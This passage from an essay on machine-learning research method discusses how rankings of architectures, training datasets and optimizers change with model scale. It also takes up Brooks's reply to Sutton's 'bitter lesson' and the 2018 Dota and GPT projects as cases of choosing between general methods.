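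Rankings of designs change with scale often enough to make the effort worthwhile. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten kinds of neural network at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The best design varied with size. The standard transformer scaled most consistently, while some designs that did well at small sizes fell behind at larger ones.

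In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) tested how well results from small models predict which collections of training text, rather than which network designs, will be better for larger models. They trained models on 25 collections and compared the collections in pairs. In about 80% of the comparisons, the better collection for a model with 150 million parameters was also the better one for a model with a billion.

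*DataDecide* also gives reason for caution about the second step. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same computation than comparing the collections at one small size. Their collections probably had similar slopes, in which case fitting curves mostly adds noise. Extrapolation should be more useful when the two methods differ a lot in how much domain knowledge they build in, as convolutional networks and transformers did in 2020. A team that compared those two on only 9 million images would have picked the one that did worse on 90 million.

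An advantage can also shrink without disappearing. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), a Stanford study, compared methods for adjusting a network's weights during training. The best new methods were about 1.4 times as fast as the standard one for a model with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for a model with 1.2 billion. A fair comparison required careful tuning of each method, and many earlier claims of larger speedups came from comparisons with a badly tuned standard method.

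### Which general method wins, and when

A measured curve describes a method as it is now. When Sennrich and Zhang retuned a neural translator, its crossover point fell to less than a hundredth of the earlier estimate, and nobody could have predicted that from a curve fitted to the untuned network. Similarly, measuring NeuroChess in 1995 would have revealed very little about AlphaZero. The procedure is therefore better for deciding whether to abandon a hand-built system in the next few years than for predicting the next 20 years.

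Rodney Brooks, who replied to Sutton's essay in 2019, argues in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (2026) that nobody can know when today's learning methods will stop being the best answer to new problems. He compares neural networks and reinforcement learning to steam power, which kept finding new uses for about 200 years before gasoline engines beat it in cars. He also argues that the successors to these learning methods will need decades of work before they are practical, so some researchers should be working on them now.

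His comparison is reasonable for replacements but inadequate for the near future, where extending a measured trend has worked fairly well. It also isn't evidence for a return to hand-built knowledge. Steam engines gave way to gasoline engines, not back to horses, and neural networks could also give way to another general method.

Sutton's rule doesn't help researchers choose between general methods either. In June 2018 OpenAI was using 128,000 processor cores to train a team of programs to play the video game *Dota 2* through self-play. The same month it released the first GPT, a language model it had trained for a month on eight graphics processors. Both projects used learning and improved with more computation. The *Dota* programs beat the world champions in 2019, but the much smaller GPT project led to today's language models.
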